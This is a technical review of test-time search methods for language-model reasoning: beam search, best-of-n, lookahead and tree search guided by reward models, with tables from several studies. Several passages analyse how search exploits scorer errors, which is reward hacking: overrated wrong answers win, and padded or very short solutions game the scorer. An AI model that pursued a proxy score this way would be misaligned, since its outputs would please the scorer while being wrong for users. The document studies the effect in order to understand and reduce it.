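Dalal and colleagues ran beam search at widths 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions covering ten subjects from MR-BEN, a reasoning benchmark. They used three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two scorers, the Math-Shepherd PRM and perplexity, which favours text to which a language model assigns high probability. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
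|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the scorer, a wider beam did not help Qwen, and it lowered Llama's performance by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the PRM as the scorer, a wider beam improved all three models by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

The declines are uncertain because each is less than two combined standard errors. At width 4, the standard errors are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. Comparing the results subject by subject might give a clearer answer.

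With the PRM, accuracy did not decline overall as the beam widened. Mistral's accuracy fell from 50.8 percent at width 2 to 47.9 percent at width 3, but recovered at width 4, the widest beam tried. The theory predicts that a PRM-guided beam would eventually become too wide, and these results neither confirm nor refute that prediction.

The results are also only a weak test of the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred a useful beam width of 1 for perplexity, and of at least 4 for the PRM, from the same accuracy figures that the theory was meant to explain. The results support the general idea that a better scorer can justify a wider beam, but not the specific formula.

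On biology questions, Mistral got 59.7 percent right using beam search with perplexity at width 4, compared with 63.0 percent using a single sample. The scores of the top two candidates were within 0.1 of each other in 44.3 percent of the 2,770 selections in this subject. In one question, the search kept a wrong path that scored −3.0405 and dropped a correct one that scored −3.0496.

Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions that a search of width 1 answered correctly and a search of width 4 answered incorrectly, and found that the wider search consistently returned the higher-scoring path. They take this as evidence for their mechanism, but the evidence is weak because a wider search will usually return higher-scoring paths, whatever the reason for its mistakes.

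### When a larger pool lowers accuracy

Under the assumptions behind n̂, choosing the highest-scoring candidate is always better than choosing one at random from the same pool. If Δ were zero, every candidate would have the same 1/n chance of being chosen. Raising the correct candidate's score by any positive Δ can only increase its chance.

What happens at n̂ is that a guarantee lapses. The proof bounds the probability that a wrong candidate wins by

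2σ² / (2σ² + Δ_eff²)

As the pool size approaches n̂, Δ_eff approaches zero and the bound approaches 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. Accuracy can still be well above chance at that point.

The model also fixes the number of correct candidates at one, whereas sampling more answers usually produces more correct ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for this case. If a share p of candidates is correct and the draws are independent, the highest-scoring of N candidates is correct with probability

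P_N = N p E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

Here Y is the score of a random correct candidate, and H(y) is the probability that a random candidate, correct or not, scores no more than y. Any of the N candidates can win. A particular candidate is a correct winner if it is correct, which has probability p, and the other N − 1 score lower. As N grows, P_N approaches the fraction of candidates at the very top of the score range that are correct.

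If scoring errors are normally distributed with the same spread for correct and wrong candidates, and Δ > 0, a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be correct. A larger pool tends to have a higher top score, so accuracy keeps rising towards 100 percent. This no longer holds if the scores of wrong candidates vary more than those of correct ones. In the next table, half of all candidates are correct. Correct candidates have a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong candidates have a mean score of 0.

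| Score | Chance of being correct if wrong scores have a standard deviation of 1 | Chance of being correct if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 69% |
| 2 | 82% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 45% |
| 4 | 97% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, a fairly high score suggests that a candidate is correct, but a very high score suggests that it is wrong. A pool of 64 has about 32 wrong candidates, and the highest-scoring of these typically scores a little above 4. Only one in seven candidates with that score is correct, whereas a candidate picked at random would be correct half the time.

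Wrong candidates can also win because their scores are consistently too high. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that when candidates have different biases, bias as well as noise affects which one wins. For example, C1 in the coat tree is wrong but always outscores everything else. If Llama's and Mistral's losses under perplexity are real, this kind of bias probably explains them, since equal independent noise would not cause them. Perplexity favours probable text, which can include common mistakes.

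Rare but very large errors are a further danger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as true quality plus an independent error and considers only candidates that score above a threshold. If extreme errors are rare enough, raising the threshold increases the candidates' average true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, candidates above a very high threshold are on average no better than random ones, because their scores come almost entirely from error.

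Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, with no sign that extreme scores were unusually common. The researchers therefore suspect that the overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured came from errors that depend on a text's quality, rather than from very large errors that are independent of it.

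Other data suggest that scoring errors are correlated. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, all written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and judged by eight language models. A randomly chosen judge accepted a wrong answer 50.7 percent of the time. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, at least six of the eight would have accepted about 15 percent of the wrong answers, but at least six accepted a third of them. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers to 53.4 percent.

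*UniScale* (2026) draws a more favourable conclusion from its own data, which is that the score is a stable signal for ranking answers. It analyzed 105,840 scored answers to 210 questions and found that the scores of wrong answers were widely spread rather than systematically high. A correct answer outscored a wrong one about 81 percent of the time. In the equal-noise model, 81 percent corresponds to Δ/σ of about 1.2 and a useful pool of only three candidates, which is too pessimistic for the reasons above. But in the table, high scores were misleading because the scores of wrong answers were widely spread. The 81 percent figure comes from random pairs of answers, so it can't show how reliable the scorer is among the very highest scores, which are the ones a large pool selects.

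A scorer's reliability can vary with the kind of problem. Iyengar looked at Weaver, a scorer that combines many judges and reward models. Choosing the answer Weaver scored highest from pools of 4 to 64 candidates gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same rule gave only about 43 percent, while using a single judge's verdict gave 46 to 49 percent.

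As the previous section explained, a scorer that only accepts or rejects answers limits accuracy if it accepts some wrong ones. But a larger pool of answers does not lower accuracy, because all accepted answers are tied and adding more does not favour answers with more extreme scores.

Extra attempts can still do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used unit tests to check programs for HumanEval, a set of coding problems. They gave 1 point for a correct program that passed, a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and nothing if no program passed. Even without counting the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

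### Selecting at every step

Beam search selects candidates at every step rather than only once. Suppose 1 percent of candidates are wrong but outscore everything else. A pool of m candidates contains at least one such candidate with probability 1 − 0.99^m. This probability is 4 percent for a pool of 4, 15 percent for 16, 47 percent for 64 and 92 percent for 256.

Now suppose a search keeps only the best of 16 candidates at each of ten steps. The probability that at least one of the 160 candidates is a trap is 1 − 0.99^160, or 80 percent, compared with 15 percent for a single selection among 16 finished answers. Best-of-160 would also meet a trap 80 percent of the time. The risk is higher because the search scores 160 candidates instead of 16, and spreading them over ten steps doesn't add to it.

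Stepwise search compares less favorably when the budget is the amount of text generated. The ten-step search writes 160 steps, as much text as 16 complete answers, while best-of-160 writes 1,600 steps. For the same amount of text, scoring every step creates ten times as many chances for a scoring error to decide the outcome as scoring only complete answers.

A program can also choose something in between. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats beam search and best-of-n as two ends of one method, which differ in how many steps the base model writes between calls to the scorer. Applied to the example, with pools of 16 and answers of ten steps, this gives:

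| Steps between selections | Selections | Candidates scored | Chance of meeting a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 160 | 80% |
| 2 | 5 | 80 | 55% |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 28% |
| 10 | 1 | 16 | 15% |

These figures assume that traps are equally common among single steps and finished answers. Whether this holds depends partly on how the program combines the step scores. If one overrated step is enough to make an answer win, then 9.6 percent of ten-step answers are traps, and best-of-16 also selects a trap 80 percent of the time. Under a minimum rule, one inflated step cannot make up for low scores on the other steps.

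They also treat every error as independent, but candidates that continue the same prefix may share part of their error. Smith and Winkler note that such shared errors reduce maximization bias. If two equally good options are each equally likely to score too high or too low, at least one scores too high 75 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 50 percent of the time when their errors always agree. An error shared by all continuations of one prefix does not change their ranking relative to each other. It can, however, worsen the choice between prefixes, because an overrated prefix raises the scores of all its continuations, and these can fill the beam.

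The same bias affects reinforcement-learning methods that plan by taking the highest of several learned value estimates. Token-level decoding makes far more selections, so small errors have more chances to accumulate.

Best-of-n isn't safe from large pools either. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that it suffers from reward hacking when n is large. Leaving out constants, their bound on the lost quality has the form

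C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

where C measures how unlikely the base model is to write the best answer and ε is the scorer's typical error on the base model's answers. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer becomes more likely to appear. The second term grows because the search has more opportunities to find a scoring error. This is an upper bound on the loss, so it doesn't mean that accuracy must fall on every problem.

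Yu and colleagues attribute the scaling flaw they found to selection failures. With more candidates, more problems had a valid path in the pool, but the scorer barely improved at choosing one and sometimes got worse.

### Pruned prefixes and long answers

Because beam search cannot return to a pruned prefix, even perfect scores at every later step cannot save an answer after erroneous pruning.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* proves that erroneous pruning can happen without a learned scorer. In its version of beam search, the program samples N next tokens after each prefix, estimates each token's probability from how often it appears, and keeps the prefixes with the highest estimated probability. A very unlikely token can be sampled by chance, and its estimated probability is then at least 1/N, far above its true probability. If this happens with enough tokens,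 the prefixes containing them can displace the correct prefix from the beam.

The paper constructs a case in which beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time unless N, the number of samples per prefix, exceeds C²/16, where 1/C is the probability of the correct token. If that probability is 2 percent, C is 50 and the threshold is about 156 samples. The construction requires a vocabulary much larger than C⁴, which is 6.25 million tokens here and far more than language models use. It proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. If beam search ignores tokens that appear too rarely in the sample, the number of samples it needs grows roughly with C instead of C², provided the correct prefix is clearly more probable than the alternatives.

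Without that condition, more sampling may not help. In another example from the paper, a beam of width 1 drops the correct answer at least three quarters of the time at any sample size. Larger samples improve the estimate of a token's probability, but they cannot fix a ranking that favours the wrong prefix.

Pruning also has a large advantage, especially for long answers. If each of ten steps is correct half the time, only one answer in 1,024 is correct throughout, so best-of-16 will rarely have a correct answer to choose. A stepwise search needs only one good continuation in each pool of 16, which it will almost always find.

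We can use the 1 percent example to weigh this benefit against the extra risk. Suppose any wrong step ruins an answer and the scorer always picks a correct candidate when no trap is present. Both methods write the same amount of text.

| Chance that a step is correct | One answer is correct | Best-of-16 succeeds | Stepwise search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 85% | 20% |
| 80% | 11% | 72% | 20% |
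| 70% | 3% | 32% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |

Stepwise search gets the same result in every row because almost only traps can make it fail. When the base model is good, stepwise search does much worse than best-of-16 and even worse than a single sample. It does much better than both when the base model rarely finishes a correct answer, even though it meets a trap four times out of five.

The crossover depends on the invented trap rate, but the pattern resembles what Liu and colleagues found with small base models, where best-of-n was better on easy problems and beam search was better on harder ones. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* reports a similar advantage for beam search in a simulation where each step had an 80 percent chance of success. As answers grew longer, best-of-n and majority voting lost accuracy quickly, while beam search lost much less. Beam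 search pruned using the base model's probabilities and used a reward model only at the end, so the simulation shows the benefit of early pruning but not the risk of using a flawed reward model at every step.

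## Beam search and lookahead against process reward models

Two studies of beam search with a learned scorer reached findings that seem to conflict but can both be true, because the studies used nearly the same algorithm and measured its output differently. Snell and colleagues found that large searches do harm on easy problems, while Yu and colleagues found that search falls furthest behind on hard ones.

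### The beam search loop

Step-level beam search has three settings: the number of candidates per round (K), the number of prefixes it keeps (b) and the maximum number of rounds (T).

```
1  Sample K first steps from the base model.
2  Score all K prefixes.
3  Keep the b prefixes with the highest scores.
4  From each of these, sample K/b next steps, which gives K prefixes again.
5  Repeat lines 2 to 4 until the solutions end or T rounds have passed.
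6  Return the finished solutions, or choose one answer from them.
```

The scorer guides the search in line 2. Snell and colleagues use its estimate at the newest step, so they need no rule for combining scores from earlier steps. They allow up to 40 rounds, while Yu and colleagues allow up to 10 on GSM8K and 30 on MATH.

Snell and colleagues end the search with K solutions and choose one answer by weighted best-of-n, while Yu and colleagues end with b solutions and count the problem as solved if any of them is correct.

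Snell and colleagues kept one in every M of their N candidates and sampled M continuations from each surviving prefix, so a larger M pruned more harshly. They tried M = 4 and M = √N. Yu and colleagues kept one candidate in eight.

| Search | Candidates per round | Prefixes kept | Shared first step under random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell, M = 4, smallest budget | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| Snell, M = 4, largest budget | 256 | 64 | 11% |
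| Snell, M = √N, largest budget | 256 | 16 | 45% |
| Yu, smallest budget | 8 | 1 | 100% |
| Yu, largest budget | 256 | 32 | 24% |

The last column shows how quickly a beam loses variety even without a biased scorer. If the program kept b prefixes at random, two survivors would share a parent with probability (K/b − 1)/(K − 1), because K/b − 1 of the other K − 1 candidates are siblings. The column gives the chance that two survivors descend from the same first step after ten further rounds, which cannot happen with independent samples. A real scorer will probably narrow the beam faster, since siblings share most of their text and tend to get similar scores.

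### Looking ahead before pruning

Lookahead search changes only line 2. The base model extends each candidate by up to k more steps, and the scorer rates the candidate by scoring the end of this preview. Snell and colleagues generate previews at temperature 0, so the base model always takes its most probable token and there is no random variation between previews. If the scorer is accurate, a larger k should give better estimates, because less of the solution remains to be predicted.

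The coat tree from the first section shows how lookahead can backfire, because it relies less on early scores but more on late ones. Ordinary beam search with b = 2 keeps A and B and returns the correct answer, B1. If one-step previews lead to A1, B1 and C1, which score 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, lookahead rightly drops A, which has no correct continuation. But it keeps C, and the search then returns C1, the overrated wrong answer. Adding up the scores for each final answer, as Snell and colleagues do, would recover the correct answer here, since the total is 1.70 for "50" and 0.95 for "48".

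The previews also use computation. Snell and colleagues count lookahead as N × (k + 1) generations, so a budget of 256 allows 128 candidates per round with k = 1 and 64 with k = 3.

Yu and colleagues tried an extreme version of lookahead, in which the base model completes every candidate solution once. They combined the completed solution's score r with the ordinary prefix score v as λr + (1 − λ)v, using the same value model for both. They measured how often a selection round kept at least one valid prefix when one was available. Using only the completed solution's score (λ = 1) worked best among the λ values they tried, raising this rate by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. An equal mixture lowered it by 0.8 points on MATH.

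These gains are small for the extra computation they require. In a ten-step solution, completing every candidate in every round means generating 5.5 times as much text as ordinary beam search. Yu and colleagues compared the two methods at the same number of candidates, so their result shows that a preview can improve selection, but not that the improvement justifies the extra computation.

### Where larger searches lowered accuracy

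The 2024 experiments by Snell and colleagues were the first clear case of beam search guided by a learned scorer becoming less accurate as its budget grew. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on 500 test questions from MATH, and compared best-of-n, beam search, and lookahead with k = 1 and k = 3 at budgets of up to 256 generations. All the methods used the same scorer.

That scorer was well matched to the base model. The team first trained one on PRM800K's human labels, but even best-of-n could easily exploit it. They suspected a mismatch in style, since GPT-4 had written the solutions in that dataset. So they had PaLM 2 write 16 solutions per question and complete each solution 16 times from every step, then trained the scorer on how often those completions succeeded. The problems described below arose even with this scorer.

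At small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-n. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often fell behind. Lookahead generally did worst.

The averages hide a sharp difference between easy and hard questions. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers per question and sorted the questions into five equal-sized groups by the base model's success rate. They then compared best-of-n with beam search at M = 4 and budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

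| Difficulty group | What happened as the budget grew |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search lost accuracy, but best-of-n did not |
| 3 and 4 | Beam search consistently beat best-of-n |
| 5 (hardest) | No method made much progress |

Each group has only 100 questions, so an accuracy of 80 percent would have a standard error of 4 points. Because every method answered the same questions, comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise than this standard error suggests.

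Snell and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much search can improve on the base model's solutions. On easy questions, the base model already writes good solutions and the scorer mostly judges them correctly, so further optimization mainly amplifies whatever features the scorer wrongly rewards. On harder questions, the base model rarely finds a correct solution on its own, so the benefit of guidance outweighs the harm from scoring errors.

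The beam width supports the first part of this explanation. With M = 4, the search keeps one prefix per round at a budget of 4 and 64 at a budget of 256. The larger search can keep far more correct prefixes, and the base model generates plenty of them on easy questions. A shortage of correct candidates is therefore unlikely to have caused the decline. The larger pools probably contained more wrong candidates with inflated scores.

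The padded and very short solutions the team found also suggest exploitation. Beam search compares prefixes after the same number of rounds, although some may be much closer to an answer than others. Suppose one prefix already states a plausible answer and scores 0.9, while another is halfway through sound reasoning and scores 0.6 because the base model could still make a mistake. The search ranks the first higher, even if its answer is wrong. Padding can survive because an empty step is unlikely to lower a high score, whereas a real calculation might. This mechanism is a conjecture, but it would produce both kinds of solution.

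The main comparison measures accuracy, not the average score of the returned answers, so these examples are the best evidence that the search did harm by exploiting the scorer.

The evidence on lookahead is harder to interpret. Snell and colleagues first suggested that lookahead did poorly because it uses extra computation and is better able to exploit the scorer. The conference version, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives only the extra computation as the likely reason. It adds that lookahead might do better with larger budgets or a value function trained during tree search. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations because, at equal budgets, lookahead has fewer candidates as well as different scores.

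### Choosing a method by difficulty

If beam search helps on some questions and hurts on others, a program could choose the method for each question. Snell and colleagues tested this by splitting the questions in each difficulty group in half. They chose the method that did best on one half, measured its accuracy on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

With this rule, 16 generations gave nearly the same accuracy as best-of-n with 64. A deployed system would not have access to the true success rates, so the team also estimated difficulty from the scorer's average rating of 2,048 sampled answers. The estimate worked about as well as the true rates at low budgets but lost some of its advantage at higher ones.

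The fourfold saving doesn't include the compute used to measure difficulty. That measurement takes 2,048 answers per question, 128 times as many as the 16-generation search it is meant to guide. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training a model to predict difficulty from the question alone. Their result shows how much compute a good choice of method could save, but users can't obtain that saving without such a shortcut.

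The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still recommends beam search for hard questions and low budgets. The conference version of the study by Snell and colleagues cites two later projects that reproduced its main findings with open models. In one of them, by Liu and colleagues, the best method also depended on the size of the base model, so choosing a method by question difficulty alone has limits.

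### How pruning reduces coverage

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling on coverage, the number of problems a method can solve at all. They fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and guided each with either a value model or a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. They measured coverage at 1 to 32 finished answers and averaged over three runs.

The GSM8K scaling flaw described in the first section appeared with both base models and both kinds of scorer. On MATH, search with the value model had lost its lead once there were four answers, and it trailed by about 20 points at 32 answers.

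The next table breaks down the MATH results for DeepSeekMath by the dataset's own difficulty levels. Each number is the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points.

| MATH level | Value model, 1 answer | Value model, 32 answers | PRM, 1 answer | PRM, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
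| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

With one finished answer, search helped at every difficulty level, and most at the intermediate ones. With 32 finished answers, it was behind at every level. The value model's deficit grew steadily with difficulty, while the PRM's was largest at levels 3 and 4. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data made the PRM worse than the value model.

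It is tempting to conclude that the scorers were worse at judging hard problems. But loss of variety alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose that 32 related answers from beam search are worth only five independent attempts, whatever the difficulty:

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Coverage of 32 independent attempts | Coverage of 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |
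| 30% | 100% | 83% | 17 points |
| 10% | 97% | 41% | 56 points |
| 1% | 28% | 5% | 23 points |

On easy problems, five attempts are enough, so the lost variety does almost no harm. It does the most harm on problems that many attempts would probably solve but a few would not. On the hardest problems the difference shrinks again, because even 32 attempts usually fail. The figure of five is invented, and real searches also gain by steering towards better prefixes. Still, the calculation shows that a larger deficit on harder problems does not by itself mean that the scorer judges them less accurately.

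Yu and colleagues examined every round of value-model search with 64 candidates and eight surviving prefixes to find out where searches failed. They had the base model complete each candidate prefix several times and called the prefix valid if any completion reached the correct answer. A failed search counted as a generation failure if some round produced no valid prefix, and as a selection failure if the search discarded every valid prefix it had produced in a round.

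Selection caused between 77.1 percent (MATH with Mistral) and 88.6 percent (GSM8K with DeepSeekMath) of the failures. It failed most often when only a small fraction of the candidates were valid prefixes. Sampling prefixes according to their scores retained a valid one more often than always keeping the top eight.

These percentages depend on a generous definition of a valid prefix. On MATH, one success in 16 completions was enough, so some of the "valid" prefixes that the search discarded would rarely have led to a correct answer. The test could also miss valid prefixes, especially on GSM8K, where the base model wrote only four completions. A prefix with a 10 percent chance of success would fail all four about two thirds of the time. The figures are good evidence that selection was the main bottleneck, but they don't give an exact count of the failures that perfect scoring would have prevented.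 They also apply only to the value model, since the team did not repeat the analysis with the PRM.

Search also did worse on unfamiliar material. When Yu and colleagues left the hardest MATH level out of training, the value model's deficit on that level at 32 answers grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points, while the PRM's grew only from 37.8 to 39.1. The base models had not trained on that level either, so the comparison changes both the model that generates the solutions and the model that scores them.

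### Why the two studies differ

The largest searches in the two studies were similar in size, with 256 candidates per round. The studies differed mainly in how they measured success. Snell and colleagues checked whether the program returned the right answer, and compared beam search with best-of-n using the same scorer. Yu and colleagues checked whether any finished answer was right, and compared beam search with repeated sampling, which discards nothing.

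A search can therefore be ahead on one measure and behind on the other. For example, on 100 hard problems, repeated sampling might produce a correct answer for 80, but best-of-n might select one for only 30. Beam search might produce a correct answer for only 55 but return one for 40, because a larger share of its finished answers is correct. It would then be 10 points ahead in accuracy and 25 points behind in coverage.

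On easy problems, the reverse can happen. Both methods may have coverage close to 100 percent, so there can be almost no deficit by Yu and colleagues' measure. Beam search can still lose accuracy if it fills the final pool with overrated wrong answers. The two studies also define difficulty differently. Snell and colleagues used the base model's success rate, which they found more useful for predicting the effect of search than the human-assigned levels in MATH.

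The accuracy losses on Snell and colleagues' easy groups are therefore the better evidence of overoptimization. Yu and colleagues' main curves show a different problem, because the coverage of beam search kept rising even as it fell behind. Their failure analysis suggests that the search pruned prefixes it should have kept, and a widening gap is expected when finished answers share ancestors. A scorer that ranked finished answers perfectly would recover the accuracy lost on Snell and colleagues' easy groups if correct answers were still in the pool, but it would come too late in Yu and colleagues' case because the search had already discarded the prefixes that led to correct answers.

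### Replications from 2026

Newer experiments show much larger declines than Snell and colleagues found. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) ran beam search with four scorers at budgets of 4, 8, 20 and 100. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500 and on GAOKAO2023, a set of Chinese university entrance exam problems.

| Base model and problems | PRM, 4 | PRM, 8 | PRM, 20 | PRM, 100 | CRM, 100 | PUM, 100 |
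|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 66.4 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 69.2 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GAOKAO2023 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 42.3 | 66.9 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 43.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 23.0 | 65.6 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GAOKAO2023 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 41.0 | 27.0 | 53.3 | 63.9 |

With the PRM, accuracy was lower at a budget of 100 than at 20 for every base model and problem set. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 almost halved between budgets of 8 and 100, which is far too much to be sampling noise on 500 problems. The best budget also varied: it was the second smallest for Llama on MATH-500 and 20 for Qwen. Even if a maximum useful beam width exists, as *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* predicts, no single value would suit all these cases.

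However, more search helped CRM, a conditional reward model that predicts when a solution first goes wrong and ties this to the final outcome. CRM was more accurate at 100 than at 4 in all four cases, even though it learned from the same Math-Shepherd labels as the PRM. How a scorer uses its labels can therefore determine whether a larger search helps, even if the labels are noisy.

Zhou and colleagues' prefix utility model (PUM) did best at every budget. Its training data come from six small language models that try each problem with and without a given prefix. The increase in their success rate with the prefix is its "gain", which Zhou and colleagues present as a better target than the success rate alone. At a budget of 100, PUM beat a value-style scorer trained on the same solutions by 6 to 21 points.

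The subtraction in this definition cannot explain PUM's lead. All prefixes in a search belong to the same problem, so the success rate without a prefix is the same for each of them, and subtracting it doesn't change their order. PUM's lead more likely comes from other parts of its training, such as averaging over several models and learning from direct comparisons between prefixes of one problem.

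In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-1.7B as the base model and varied the number of candidates while keeping four prefixes per round. They also tested the same scorers in best-of-n, which allows a comparison on MATH-500. The first result column is an average over n from 8 to 128.

| Scorer | Best-of-n | Beam, 16 candidates | Beam, 32 | Beam, 48 |
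|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human step labels | 76.0 | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Trained on final outcomes | 77.9 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| Trained on both, with a standard PRM loss | 78.8 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| CRM with added outcome labels | 78.6 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.9 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| RSP, the team's own method | 78.3 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

A single answer from the base model was correct 65.8 percent of the time. Beam search with the scorer trained on human step labels did worse than that at every budget, yet best-of-n with the same scorer gained about 10 points. The scorer was evidently useful for judging finished solutions but poor at judging unfinished ones. The team trained it on only a fifth of PRM800K, so the result may reflect the small dataset more than human labels in general.

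Tripling the number of candidates changed little for most of the scorers. Yu and colleagues had also found that extra candidates did not help when the number of surviving prefixes stayed the same. RSP was the exception, rising from 76.0 to 79.8 percent. RSP estimates the chance that each step introduces an error and the chance that the step repairs an earlier one, so a prefix can regain a high score after a correction.

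Gan and colleagues also trained RSP on each kind of label separately. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors, it scored 58.3 with step labels alone, slightly above the 56.2 with outcome labels alone. But step labels were worse for guiding beam search, where they averaged 59.7 percent over MATH-500 and a set of Gaokao problems, compared with 69.5 percent for outcome labels. The two versions may have been trained on different amounts of data, since the standard training mix contained three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one.

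CRM scaled well in one of the two 2026 studies but trailed best-of-n by about 9 points in the other. The studies used different training data for CRM and different base models, so neither result settles how good the method is in general. Both used base models of at most 8 billion parameters for beam search, so it remains unclear from these results whether the strongest current models, which can reason at length and correct themselves before answering, would suffer the same losses.

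### Judge-guided search that kept improving

The clearest contrary evidence comes from open-ended questions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose language model as a judge, which scored each partial answer from 0 to 100 on how likely it was to become a good complete one. They tested 200 science and 200 medical questions, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the final answers.

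Their searches used 4, 8 or 20 candidates and kept a quarter of them in each round. Each pair in the table gives the grade with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, then the grade with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge.

| Base model and subject | One answer, no search | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | 37.6 / 41.5 | 40.2 / 44.7 | 46.3 / 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | 40.5 / 45.7 | 45.4 / 49.1 | 51.0 / 54.8 |
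| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 30.7 / 38.1 | 36.4 / 46.4 | 44.9 / 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | 46.4 / 53.0 | 55.6 / 61.9 | 60.4 / 66.0 |

Grades rose with the budget in all eight combinations of base model, judge and subject. Larger beam searches therefore do not always give worse results, and beam search can help in subjects other than mathematics.

However, the judge could read the rubric that the grader would later apply to the question. The proxy score and the measure of true quality therefore rested on the same criteria, which made them much less likely to diverge. A deployed system would rarely have a detailed rubric for a user's question. The grader is also a language model, so it may share some of the judge's preferences.

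Even with the rubric, beam search did worse than best-of-n at a small budget. With four candidates, its average grade over the eight combinations was 0.9 points below that of a single unsearched answer, while best-of-4 with the same judges was 7.8 points above the single answer. Snell and colleagues found the opposite at small budgets on mathematics. With four candidates, the search keeps only one prefix per round, so it cannot recover from a single bad choice.

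The search rules may also have disadvantaged Llama. A step ended at every line break, and the search stopped after 30 steps, so it cut off any answer longer than 30 lines. If Llama tends to write long lists or many short paragraphs, this could explain part of its deficit on science questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not test this.

The search budgets were also small. Snell and colleagues searched with up to 256 candidates. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 with the ordinary PRM also rose steadily as the number of candidates increased from 4 to 20, but then fell at 100. A search that stops at 20 candidates could miss a similar decline.

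## Monte Carlo tree search with learned evaluations

Unlike beam search, Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and chooses at each iteration which prefix the base model extends next. A branch with a poor early score can therefore recover, but an overrated branch can also use much of the search budget. How much it uses depends on how the program combines the scores collected below each prefix.

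### One iteration, and one overrated answer

As the first section described, each iteration selects a promising prefix, expands it with a new step, evaluates the result and backs it up along the path. The most widely used version, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), selects the step that maximizes Q(s,a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), where the second term is a bonus for rarely visited steps. The evaluation result R is the score of either the new prefix or a full answer that the base model completes from it. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) gives the standard backup rule, which updates a value Q based on n visits to (nQ + R)/(n + 1), the average of all results so far.

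Many systems for language models use a different bonus, c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)), where P(s,a) is the probability that the base model writes step a. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this variant, called PUCT. PUCT gives improbable steps a small bonus, which keeps the search close to what the base model would write.

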